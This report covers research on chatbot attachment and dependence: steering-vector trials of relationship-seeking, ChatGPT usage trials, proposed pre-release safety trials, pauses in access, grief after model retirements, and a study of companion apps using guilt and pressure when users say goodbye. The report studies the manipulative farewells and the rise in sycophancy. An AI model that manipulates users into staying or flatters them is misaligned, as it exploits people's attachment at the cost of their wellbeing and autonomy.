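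Testers choose hard cases because a random sample would contain too few of them to compare two models. In the version with one hard conversation in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would include only about ten hard ones. Companies can use live traffic to estimate how common hard cases are. Even then, the result would be a rate of bad replies, which doesn't show how those replies are spread across users. Twenty bad replies might go to twenty people, or all to the same person over three weeks, and the risk of dependence could be quite different.

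### Using model tests as a screen

Failing a model test should count for more than passing one. If a new version often discourages simulated users from seeing their friends, the company has enough reason to fix it before release, and it would be wrong to expose people to it for twelve weeks just to confirm the problem. If the version passes, the company has ruled out some obvious faults but learned little about slow-onset harm. Drug companies can skip a human abuse potential study when animal studies and adverse event data raise no concerns. Chatbot companies shouldn't skip human studies on similar grounds, because they don't yet know how well their tests predict what happens to people.

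A screening test also needs a positive control. The testers could instruct a chatbot to act needy, ask for daily visits and sulk when the user leaves, then run it through the same scenarios as the ordinary version without telling the graders which was which. If the needy version scored 0.95 and the ordinary one 0.96, the test would be useless, even though both scores were high. Testers should also include subtler versions, because a test that catches only sulking would pass Tom's polite companion.

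Researchers could go further by running the standard model tests on chatbots that people have already used in a trial. The British team's four-week trial used versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold to strongly relationship-seeking. Researchers could then see whether the test scores put these versions in the same order as participants' weekly reliance and their intentions to seek AI companionship. Four weeks may be too short for the worst harms, and intentions are only a surrogate for them, but the comparison would check the tests against changes in real people.

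## Trials that expose people to a chatbot for weeks

Two research teams have given chatbots to large groups of people for about a month and measured what changed. Both randomly assigned participants to different versions or uses of the chatbot. A factor such as prior loneliness can distort results by affecting both chatbot use and the outcome, which is called confounding. Random assignment deals with this by spreading lonely people roughly evenly across the groups.

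### Setting the dose with a steering vector

Kirk and colleagues ran the larger trial in Britain between April and June 2025. They recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 talked to a chatbot at least once and 1,820 reached the final session four weeks later. Sessions took place every weekday and lasted five to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

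Each person in the month-long trial got one of five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers also randomised whether the conversations were about personal and emotional matters or UK policy debates, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

All five versions used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, with one adjustment. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction. To find one for relationship-seeking, the team assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies. Each pair had one relationship-seeking reply, which might include jokes, expressions of emotion or claims of personal experience, and one relationship-avoiding reply. The team then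 trained the vector so that adding it to the activations made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

A multiplier, written λ, sets how much of the vector the model receives:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1 the researchers added a full copy of the vector, at 0.5 they added half, and at 0 the model behaved as usual. At −1 they subtracted a full copy, which made the model colder.

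Steering a model keeps its relationship-seeking steadier than telling it to be warm, because participants can undo an instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, strongly steered versions moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models that followed written instructions moved by about four points.

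The model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than participants encountered. People with a warm version therefore probably also had one that agreed with them more, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

### Liking fell while separation distress rose

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero), in points on scales from 0 to 100.

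| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2, not significant | Little change in the gap |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and the end |

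The gap in engagingness between the warm and cold versions narrowed about equally because people tired of the warm ones, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, and because they got used to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19. Over twenty sessions a warm chatbot lost about three points out of 100, so participants became only slightly less keen on it.

Separation distress, the sadness participants reported each Friday when the week's conversations ended, rose a little faster with warmer versions of the chatbot (p = 0.045). Kirk and colleagues treat this as a sign of wanting, and conclude that liking and wanting had begun to diverge. They acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships, but people in those relationships usually come to feel better understood, whereas the trial's participants came to feel less understood.

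Sadness is an indirect measure of wanting, since a viewer can be sad when a television series ends without wanting to watch another. The intention to seek AI companionship in future is a more direct measure. It was higher after a month with a warm chatbot, but a single conversation with one had no detectable effect on it a month later. Repetition therefore seems to matter, as expected if the effect develops slowly.

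Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people found the warmest version overbearing. The researchers tested only five levels, so the true peak could lie some distance from 0.5. This result limits the analogy with drug studies, which include doses well above the planned one, because a chatbot trial that tested only an extreme version might miss the most attractive one. The team estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as λ = 0.28, so ordinary products were already fairly close to the peak.

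The subject of conversation had a large effect too. In the first week, people who discussed emotional matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points. The chatbot's memory had much less effect. Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but this had no significant effect on how much they liked it and only small effects on other measures. The trial offers little support for the Psychiatric Times commentary that blamed memory for deepening dependence, though the commentary may still be right about longer relationships.

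This attachment did not come with better health. Emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and wellbeing, was the same with warm and cold versions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect of warmth in either direction. Social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, showed no significant difference either. People felt 2.5 points more positive after talking to a warm version than after a cold one, but this advantage faded over the month. Those who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

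### The four profiles and the number needed to harm

Averages can hide people who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant by estimating whether liking rose or fell from session to session and whether separation distress rose or fell from week to week.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Separation distress fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

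The 23.0% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers call "signals of dependency formation". They then tested whether relationship-seeking versions put more people in this group, and expressed the answer as a number needed to harm. This is how many people would have to use one version instead of the other for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

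The statistical test produced an odds ratio, which has to be turned back into risks first. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. For relationship-seeking versions the odds ratio was 1.28. The published figures fit a risk of about 20.8% with the colder versions, and the conversion then runs as follows:

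1. A risk of 20.8% equals odds of 0.208 / 0.792, or 0.263.
2. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.336 for the warmer versions.
3. Odds of 0.336 equal a risk of 0.336 / 1.336, or 25.2%.
4. The risks differ by 4.4 percentage points, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23.

For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this profile. Comparing people who had emotional conversations with a warm version to people who discussed policy with a cold one gave an odds ratio of 1.70 and a number needed to harm of 11.

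A person could fit the profile without suffering any harm, so these numbers don't mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent. They also don't apply to rarer outcomes. If 2% of people using a cold chatbot became truly dependent and the odds ratio were still 1.28, the number needed to harm would be about 183.

### How well the result holds up

The figure of 23 rests on a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. This is acceptable, since the FDA recommends one-sided tests for comparisons of drug liking, but it halves the p-value when the result goes in the expected direction. The p-value of 0.025 would be 0.05 in a two-sided test, right at the usual threshold. By a rough calculation, the odds ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.00 to 1.64, so the number needed to harm could be as low as 11, or there could be no effect. The statistical evidence is stronger for warm, emotional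 conversations, with a p-value of 0.002.

The profiles are noisy. Each person's trend in separation distress comes from at most four weekly answers to one question, and the classification uses only its direction. A woman whose liking fell by half a point while her sadness rose by half a point is classified the same way as one with much larger changes. If two coin tosses had decided each person's trends, 25% of participants would have landed in the dependency group. The actual figure was 23.0%, which is almost no evidence of how common dependence is. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence, because this noise should affect both groups alike.

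The rise in separation distress is also hard to interpret because it came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. By then, the Friday question about being sad that conversations were "finished this week" meant something different. Participants may have grown steadily more attached without noticing until the end, or they may have just disliked an ending. A future trial could separate these explanations by telling a random half of participants that they could keep the chatbot for another month.

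The effect of repeated exposure is also less certain than the effect of warmth. At the end of each study, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. People willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks may be fonder of chatbots or more conscientious.

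Everyone in the month-long trial used an AI, so the finding of no health benefit means that warm versions did no better than cold ones. Both could have helped or harmed people compared with no chatbot. The group that had a single conversation is the closest to a group without a chatbot. People who discussed emotions for a month had about the same emotional health as that group, and people who discussed policy had slightly better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may waste time that people could have used better, but they acknowledge that this comparison was not randomised.

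The most reliable results are therefore the simple differences between randomised versions. They are good evidence of attachment in ordinary adults, but the trial didn't measure failed attempts to cut down, so it doesn't show whether this attachment turns into dependence.

### The 28-day trial of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which looked more directly at dependence. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers combined three ways of talking to it (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or whatever the participant liked), making nine conditions. Someone with personal topics might reflect on what they were most grateful for, while someone with non-personal topics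 might discuss whether remote work makes companies more productive. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

In the October 2025 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. The researchers decided who got a voice and who got personal topics, so a difference between those groups would have been evidence of cause. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is much weaker evidence of cause, because participants chose how long to talk.

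Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week of the trial. He feels lonelier, sees fewer people and talks to ChatGPT for half an hour every night. At the end of the month, the researchers see heavy use alongside loneliness and dependence, although the break-up caused all three. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for a later event. The conversations may also have made his loneliness worse. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use.

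OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, an earlier account published jointly with the MIT team in March 2025, put more emphasis on the differences between conditions. It associated personal conversations with more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use, and said that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. Because these patterns vary with how much people chose to talk, they are not purely effects of the random assignment. OpenAI and the MIT team warned that the findings about extended daily use were not causal.

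The lack of significant effects is weak evidence of safety, because participants used the chatbot for little more than five minutes a day on average, far less than the hour a day averaged by Maya and Tom, the invented companion users. The analysis also included only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Those excluded included 644 people who missed daily tasks and 101 who used the chatbot too little. Some of them may have stopped because the conversations upset them. These exclusions can also undo part of the benefit of randomisation, because the assigned condition may affect who drops out.

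### A shift in whom people would confide in

The assigned topic did affect whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, reanalysed the trial and reported these preferences before and after it for all three topics. People could pick both a human and an AI.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
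|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues found that, after adjusting for starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high among people who discussed personal topics as among those who discussed non-personal ones. Most people still wanted to confide in a human after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT.

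Before the trial began, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, and with around 327 people in each, a gap that large would seldom arise by chance. The exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from different groups. Adjusting for the starting preference helps, but if the groups also differed in their openness to AI, that could explain part of the later shift. The effect on preferences is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

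Two shorter experiments in the same paper offer some support. After one five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. This shows that preferences can shift within minutes, but not how long the shift lasts. The comparison was also with a stranger, who is a weak substitute for a friend.

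Shi and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. They did not randomise validation, however, and people who shared more problems would have received more of it. Researchers could test whether validation causes the preference by using a steering vector to vary validation while keeping the topic the same.

### A pre-release trial for chatbots

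A company could combine these methods into a counterpart of the human abuse potential study. The proposed design below compares five groups over twelve weeks. Its primary endpoint, suggested earlier, is a failed attempt to cut down on chatbot use together with a new loss of sleep, human contact or work time.

| Group | What participants receive | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Other activity | A daily word game | Shows what would have changed anyway |
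| Plain chatbot | The new model with relationship-seeking turned down, no daily limit | Stands in for a more cautious design |
| New chatbot, limited | The release version, up to 20 minutes a day | Tests a low exposure |
| New chatbot, open | The release version, no daily limit | Tests the product as people would use it |
| Positive control | A moderately relationship-seeking version, no daily limit | Shows that the trial can detect attachment |

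Everyone would do a short daily session for the first two weeks to get to know the product, and would then use it only if they wanted to for the next ten weeks. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour and required them to talk. In this trial, the company would pay people for filling in questionnaires but not for chatting, so that coming back would be a sign that they wanted to use the product.

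Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on social health or loneliness compared with the games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A word-game habit isn't emotional dependence, but without the word-game group the researchers might have thought any lingering habit was peculiar to AI. The comparison can't be perfect because many people in that group will still use chatbots at home, so investigators would have to record that use.

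The positive control is the weakest part of the design, because no chatbot has a record comparable to oxycodone's. The best candidate is a version steered to about λ = 0.5, which produced the most attachment in the British trial. A company can steer its own model this way because it has access to the activations. But the British trial showed effects only on surrogates such as separation distress. Investigators could therefore require the positive control to increase the intention to seek AI companionship by a preset amount relative to the plain chatbot. Meeting that requirement would show that the trial can detect attachment, but not that it can detect dependence.

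#### The margin and the number of people

As with a drug, the company should have to show that any extra harm is smaller than a margin it chose in advance. Suppose it sets the margin at 2 percentage points, comparing the open version of the new chatbot with the plain one. If 2% of people in each group really meet the definition of harm, a trial with an 80% chance of success would need this many people per group:

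n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.02² ≈ 606

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the one-sided 5% test and the 80% chance of success. If 30% of participants dropped out, the company would need to recruit about 870 per group, or roughly 4,300 in all. That trial would be large but feasible, since Kirk and colleagues had 3,534 people in their two main studies.

A margin of 2 percentage points would allow up to one extra case for every 50 users, or 20,000 among a million. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number of people needed, to about 2,400 per group. Statistics can't determine how many extra cases are acceptable, and a company with a product to sell should not make that judgement alone.

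#### Length and drop-outs

Four weeks gives people little time to try to cut down and fail, but longer studies lose more participants, so twelve weeks is a compromise. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached only 439 of them (37.1%) about a year later.

Losses on that scale can make a harm look much rarer than it is. If 40 of 1,000 users become dependent, and 20% of them answer the final survey compared with 38% of everyone else, the researchers would hear from 8 dependent users and about 365 others. They would estimate the rate of dependence at 2.1% when it was really 4%. The trial should therefore keep following people who stop using the chatbot, and pay them as much for answering questions as it pays those who continue.

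#### Stopping rules

The trial needs rules for ending one person's participation and for closing a whole group. A participant who reported suicidal thoughts, or slept badly for two weeks while using the chatbot at night, would get a call from a clinician, who could move them to the plain version or end their access gradually. An independent board would review the results during the trial and could close any group that showed too much harm.

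The board would have to set its thresholds in advance, because each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm. If it tested at the 5% level five times, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. It might reasonably accept that risk, because the harm to participants from leaving a harmful group open would outweigh the money the company would lose by closing a safe one.

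In the British trial, participants could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, but they used it only for technical problems. Such a button is useful in an emergency, but someone becoming dependent may enjoy every conversation and have no reason to press it. The clinicians would also have to watch the sleep diaries and usage records.

### Why crossover and blinding work badly

Each participant should get only one version of the chatbot, although the crossover design used in drug studies, in which each person gets both treatments in turn, would need fewer people. If a person's scores on two treatments have a correlation of r, a crossover needs only (1 − r) / 2 times as many participants as a trial with separate groups, or a fifth as many at a correlation of 0.6. But the effects of the first chatbot may not wear off before the second begins. A month with a warm version changed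 people's intentions and made them more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious, and nobody knows how long such changes take to fade. A plain chatbot might also seem colder to someone who had just spent a month with a warm one.

Blinding is difficult because the treatment consists of words that the participant reads. Investigators can avoid telling people which versions exist or which one they have, but a person whose chatbot says it has been looking forward to the evening will notice that it is friendly. People may still misjudge what they have received. Participants in Britain whose chatbot had no memory still rated the relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised than the others. Expectations could also affect the results, because someone who has read about AI addiction and is asked every Friday about feeling sad may start to look for sadness.

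Investigators can still blind the people who assess the outcomes. An interviewer who doesn't know which chatbot a participant used can ask about cancelled dinners and missed shifts. Investigators can also check usage records, which don't depend on anyone's expectations. Both methods guard against bias better than a questionnaire about attachment, which participants fill in knowing how their chatbot behaves.

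### Enrolling people at risk

A chatbot trial could exclude lonely and depressed people, much as drug studies exclude anyone who is dependent. This would make the trial safer for its participants, but researchers would learn little about the people most likely to be harmed. The British sample reflected the general adult population, so even a reassuring result there would be weak evidence about someone who has nobody else to talk to.

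It would be hard to justify giving a companion designed to seem needy to a depressed person who had never used one. A more defensible trial would recruit lonely adults who already use companion apps and assign some of them to a plainer version. Nobody would receive a more relationship-seeking product than the one they had already chosen. Replacing a familiar companion may itself cause distress, however, so participants would need support and a way to go back. The trial would also miss how dependence begins, because its participants would already have been using companions for some time.

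The company could enroll new users in stages, starting with adults at low risk and admitting lonelier people once the independent board had reviewed the first results. People in a suicidal crisis should not take part, and neither should children until the adult results are in. The drawback of this order is that teenagers may respond differently and could be using the released product long before anyone has tested it on them.

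Consent needs particular care in a study of dependence. Someone who has become attached to the chatbot may hide a problem to keep their access, or feel unable to leave the study. Participants should be able to name a friend whom the clinicians may call, and they should know from the start when their access will end.

### Why trials miss rare harms

Even a large, well-run trial can miss a harm that affects few people. Suppose the true risk is p and the trial has n participants. If each person's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no cases at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that could still plausibly produce no cases, set this chance to 5%:

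(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small risk, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the upper 95% bound on the risk when none of n people comes to harm, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Participants with no cases | Highest plausible risk | Cases this would allow per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 183 | 1.6% | 16,000 |
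| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 981 | 0.31% | 3,100 |
| 1,996 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

None of the 1,996 people who started the British trial pressed the "Report Harm" button because of harm, but the risk of an event serious enough to make someone press it could still be as high as 0.15%. Each version had only about 400 users, so the bound for any single version is 0.75%. These bounds apply only to similar people who use a similar chatbot for a few minutes a day over four weeks, and they don't cover harms that take three months to appear.

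Rare harms are even harder to find if they occur mainly in a small, vulnerable group. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable and a chatbot seriously harms 5% of them. A trial of 2,000 ordinary adults would include about 20 vulnerable people and produce one case on average, which the investigators could easily attribute to chance. A trial of 2,000 vulnerable people would produce about 100 cases.

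## What happens when access stops

A month-long trial can show that people grow attached to a chatbot, but attachment may do no harm to someone who can easily give the product up. To find out who can, researchers have to take it away. Drug companies test for dependence in the same way, by stopping a drug at the end of a trial and watching for withdrawal. Researchers have now completed a similar trial of AI assistants, although most participants used them for practical tasks rather than for company.

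### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. In short daily surveys, participants reported their mood, how many people they had dealt with, and how long they had spent socialising and working.

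Mood did not differ significantly between the groups, though it should have dropped in the fourteen-day group if ordinary users went through strong withdrawal. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group (p = 0.028), roughly enough to move someone from the 50th to the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The fourteen-day group also dealt with more people each day, and this gap widened over the fortnight. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

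The true benefit may be smaller. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and estimates of small effects that only just reach significance tend to be too high. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the fourteen-day group (14%), perhaps because the bonus for complying was $80 for fourteen days and under $6 for one. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Reweighting the data for drop-out gave similar results, but reweighting corrects only for differences the researchers measured.

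How the team recruited people matters more for the question of dependence, because everyone in the trial had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week. A person who can't sleep without talking to an AI companion would probably have refused. Only 3.2% of the conversations that participants shared were about relationships or personal reflection, and the daily surveys had no questions about craving or sleep. The control group also went one day without AI, so if both groups stopped together, the comparison could have hidden any distress confined to the first day. The trial is reasonable evidence against a large drop in average mood among people who use ChatGPT for tasks, but it provides little evidence about people who use a chatbot for company.

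Social media researchers have measured craving more directly. Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, asked 51 students to stay off social networks for a week and sent them questions several times a day. Craving did not rise. Negative mood fell, but so did positive mood, so a single wellbeing score might have shown no change. The study had no control group, and only 35 students answered often enough for the mood analysis. In an earlier study that Wadsley and Ihssen review, craving and boredom increased, and about 60% of participants lapsed at least once. In other trials, people felt either better or no different without social media.

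### A monitored pause for companion users

A trial for companion users could borrow from both studies. It should recruit adults who have used a companion on most days for several months, because new users may not have become dependent. After Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, only 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a later survey had kept chatting.

Participants would keep a baseline diary for two weeks before access stopped. In *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour*, people with compulsive sexual behaviour scored higher than others on "withdrawal symptoms" before they began abstaining, and their scores improved from the third day of abstinence. Without a baseline, researchers could have mistaken a long-standing problem for withdrawal.

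Half the participants, chosen at random, would then stop using the chatbot for four weeks while the rest kept their access. Both groups would report positive mood, negative mood, craving, sleep and time with other people, three times a day in the first week and every evening after that. They would also record what they did instead of chatting. In one trial that Wadsley and Ihssen describe, students who had to limit social media spent more time on messaging apps, and someone using a companion chatbot could easily switch to another.

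Researchers can't calculate the length of the follow-up from a half-life, so they have to justify it in other ways. The randomised trial of 176 students in *Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms* (Fernandez, Kuss and colleagues, 2023) used seven days because withdrawal from most substances begins and peaks within a week. A week might catch a similar peak in chatbot users, but it would miss slower changes. In the ChatGPT trial, the gap in social contact was still growing towards the end of the second week. Teenagers in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) described quitting Character.AI and returning days or weeks later, often when their mood got worse. Four weeks without access and another four after it returns would cover both slow changes and delayed returns, and the second four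 weeks would show whether people went back to using the companion more heavily than before.

**Restoring access.** Anyone who asked for the companion back would get it the same day without losing any money. Investigators would record when each person asked, since ending the pause early is a better sign of how much someone wants the companion than a rating. The safety checks proposed for the twelve-week trial would apply here too, and the clinician could offer to restore access. The company should pay people for completing diaries, not for abstaining, because an $80 bonus for abstaining might stop someone in trouble from asking for the companion back.

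Investigators must analyze people who get their companion back as part of their assigned group. Suppose 10 of 100 people on a pause have a distress score of 80 and the other 90 have a score of 20, for an average of 26. If those ten ask for access on the third day and the investigators drop them from the analysis, the average falls to 20, and distress seems to ease although nobody feels better.

### Telling withdrawal from loneliness, grief and inconvenience

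Wadsley and Ihssen note that symptoms during a pause should last at least several hours or days to count as withdrawal, since people often feel a little low when something pleasant ends. Even lasting distress has several possible causes, which would produce different patterns.

| Cause | Expected course | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Starts within hours or days, peaks in the first week or so, then fades even without access | Renewed access, or time |
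| Return of earlier loneliness | Climbs to the level before chatbot use and stays there | Company, from people or perhaps another chatbot |
| Grief for a companion | May start with the news of the loss, and returns in waves with reminders | The return of that particular companion |
| Loss of a useful tool | Flares up when there is a task to do, and ends once the person finds a replacement | Any equally capable tool |

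These predictions have not been established, and they overlap. Distress from grief also fades, so a decline in distress alone would not prove withdrawal. Investigators could learn more by giving some participants a substitute. Suppose distress rises by 12 points in people with no chatbot, by 9 in people who get a plain assistant, and by 3 in people who get an unfamiliar companion. If the effects simply add up, losing a useful tool accounts for about 3 points, losing companionship of any kind for 6, and losing one particular companion for 3.

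The 6 points for lost companionship could reflect either withdrawal or loneliness. If they disappear by the third week in people who still spend just as much time alone, withdrawal is the better explanation. If they persist until the person makes a friend or gets the companion back, loneliness is more likely. A baseline from before the person had a companion would help, but most existing users can provide one only from memory.

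A pause should cause little grief if users are promised that access will return. Researchers can hardly delete people's AI companions permanently to study the grief that follows, but companies sometimes delete them for other reasons.

### When companies change or remove a companion

Julian De Freitas and his team studied two such changes, Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles reports that they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

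The rise was therefore about 12 percentage points larger for Replika, which fits the idea that people grieve more for a companion than for an assistant. But Replika made its change abruptly, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, and the two changes removed different things. The same team also asked Replika users how they would feel about various losses. The users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology but less than a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that they distinguish grief from disappointment, though their answers were only predictions.

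Posts also can't show whether any individual's mood changed. Suppose a forum usually has 100 posts a month, 13 of them negative. If an update adds 40 angry posts from people who had never written there, 53 of 140 posts are negative, or 38%. That would reproduce the whole Replika increase even if no regular member felt worse.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of changes. It analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments around 19 disruptions, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after, and used Reddit communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparison groups to adjust for events that affected everyone. When an average disruption began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, although the uncertainty range for suicidal thoughts included no change. If software had flagged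 2% of posts as suicidal beforehand, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%.

Disruptions that took away something central to the relationship, such as a particular model, had a larger effect on suicidal expression. When companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, the initial jump in the odds of lonely posts was 49% larger. That gap then shrank by nearly 4% a day and would have disappeared after about ten days. The quick decline looks more like adjustment than a lasting return of earlier loneliness, but lonely users may have stopped posting. The study mostly covered disruptions that had already provoked complaints, so quieter changes may do less harm.

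Two studies looked at GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored within days and retired in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described practical reliance on it, including 6% that did both. Some of the anger was about being forced to switch. Among the 72 posts that explicitly described a loss of choice, 31% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the others. The language of grief or attachment was about equally common in both groups (15% and 14%). A voluntary pause should provoke much less of this anger, so distress during a pause isn't directly comparable to distress after a forced change.

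*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from eight months of the campaign to save GPT-4o. OpenAI announced the model's final retirement on 29 January and carried it out on 13 February. Posting rose quickly after the announcement, while people could still use the model, and peaked around the retirement. Withdrawal can't begin before access stops, so the early rise must reflect something else, such as anticipated grief or an organised protest. Posting then declined gradually, which could mean that people felt better or that they lost hope of saving the model.

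Neither study had a comparison group, and both counted posts under a hashtag created to save the model. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged about ten posts each. People who barely noticed the change had no reason to join in, and some of the people most affected may have said nothing in public. The studies are good evidence that some users felt real loss, but they can't show how many did, how long it lasted or whether anyone became ill.

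### Farewells that make it harder to leave

Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with an app and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did. These tactics therefore do not depend on a long relationship, though they may be more or less common in one.

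The team then tested the tactics in a preregistered experiment with 1,161 people. Participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent | Effect on time, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
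| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | – |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 1.02 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 0.52 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 0.60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Saying that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 0.38 |

People sent about 16 times as many messages after the hint as after the neutral goodbye, but the ratio is so large mainly because they sent almost none after the neutral goodbye. They stayed 82 seconds longer after the hint. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages in every manipulative condition, but enjoyment explained neither. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, and 75.4% of these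 people had said again that they wanted to leave.

Such replies confound any measure of a user's ability to stop. Suppose Tom, the invented user who opens his app whenever he is anxious, decides to stop at midnight. He stops on time if the app wishes him good night, but on a second app that says it has something to tell him, he stays five more minutes and sends six more messages. Judging by a usage log, he would seem to have less control on the second app, although his resolve was the same and he may have spent the five minutes trying to leave. The goodbye choice that ended the British trial would be just as hard to interpret if the chatbot had pleaded with people to stay.

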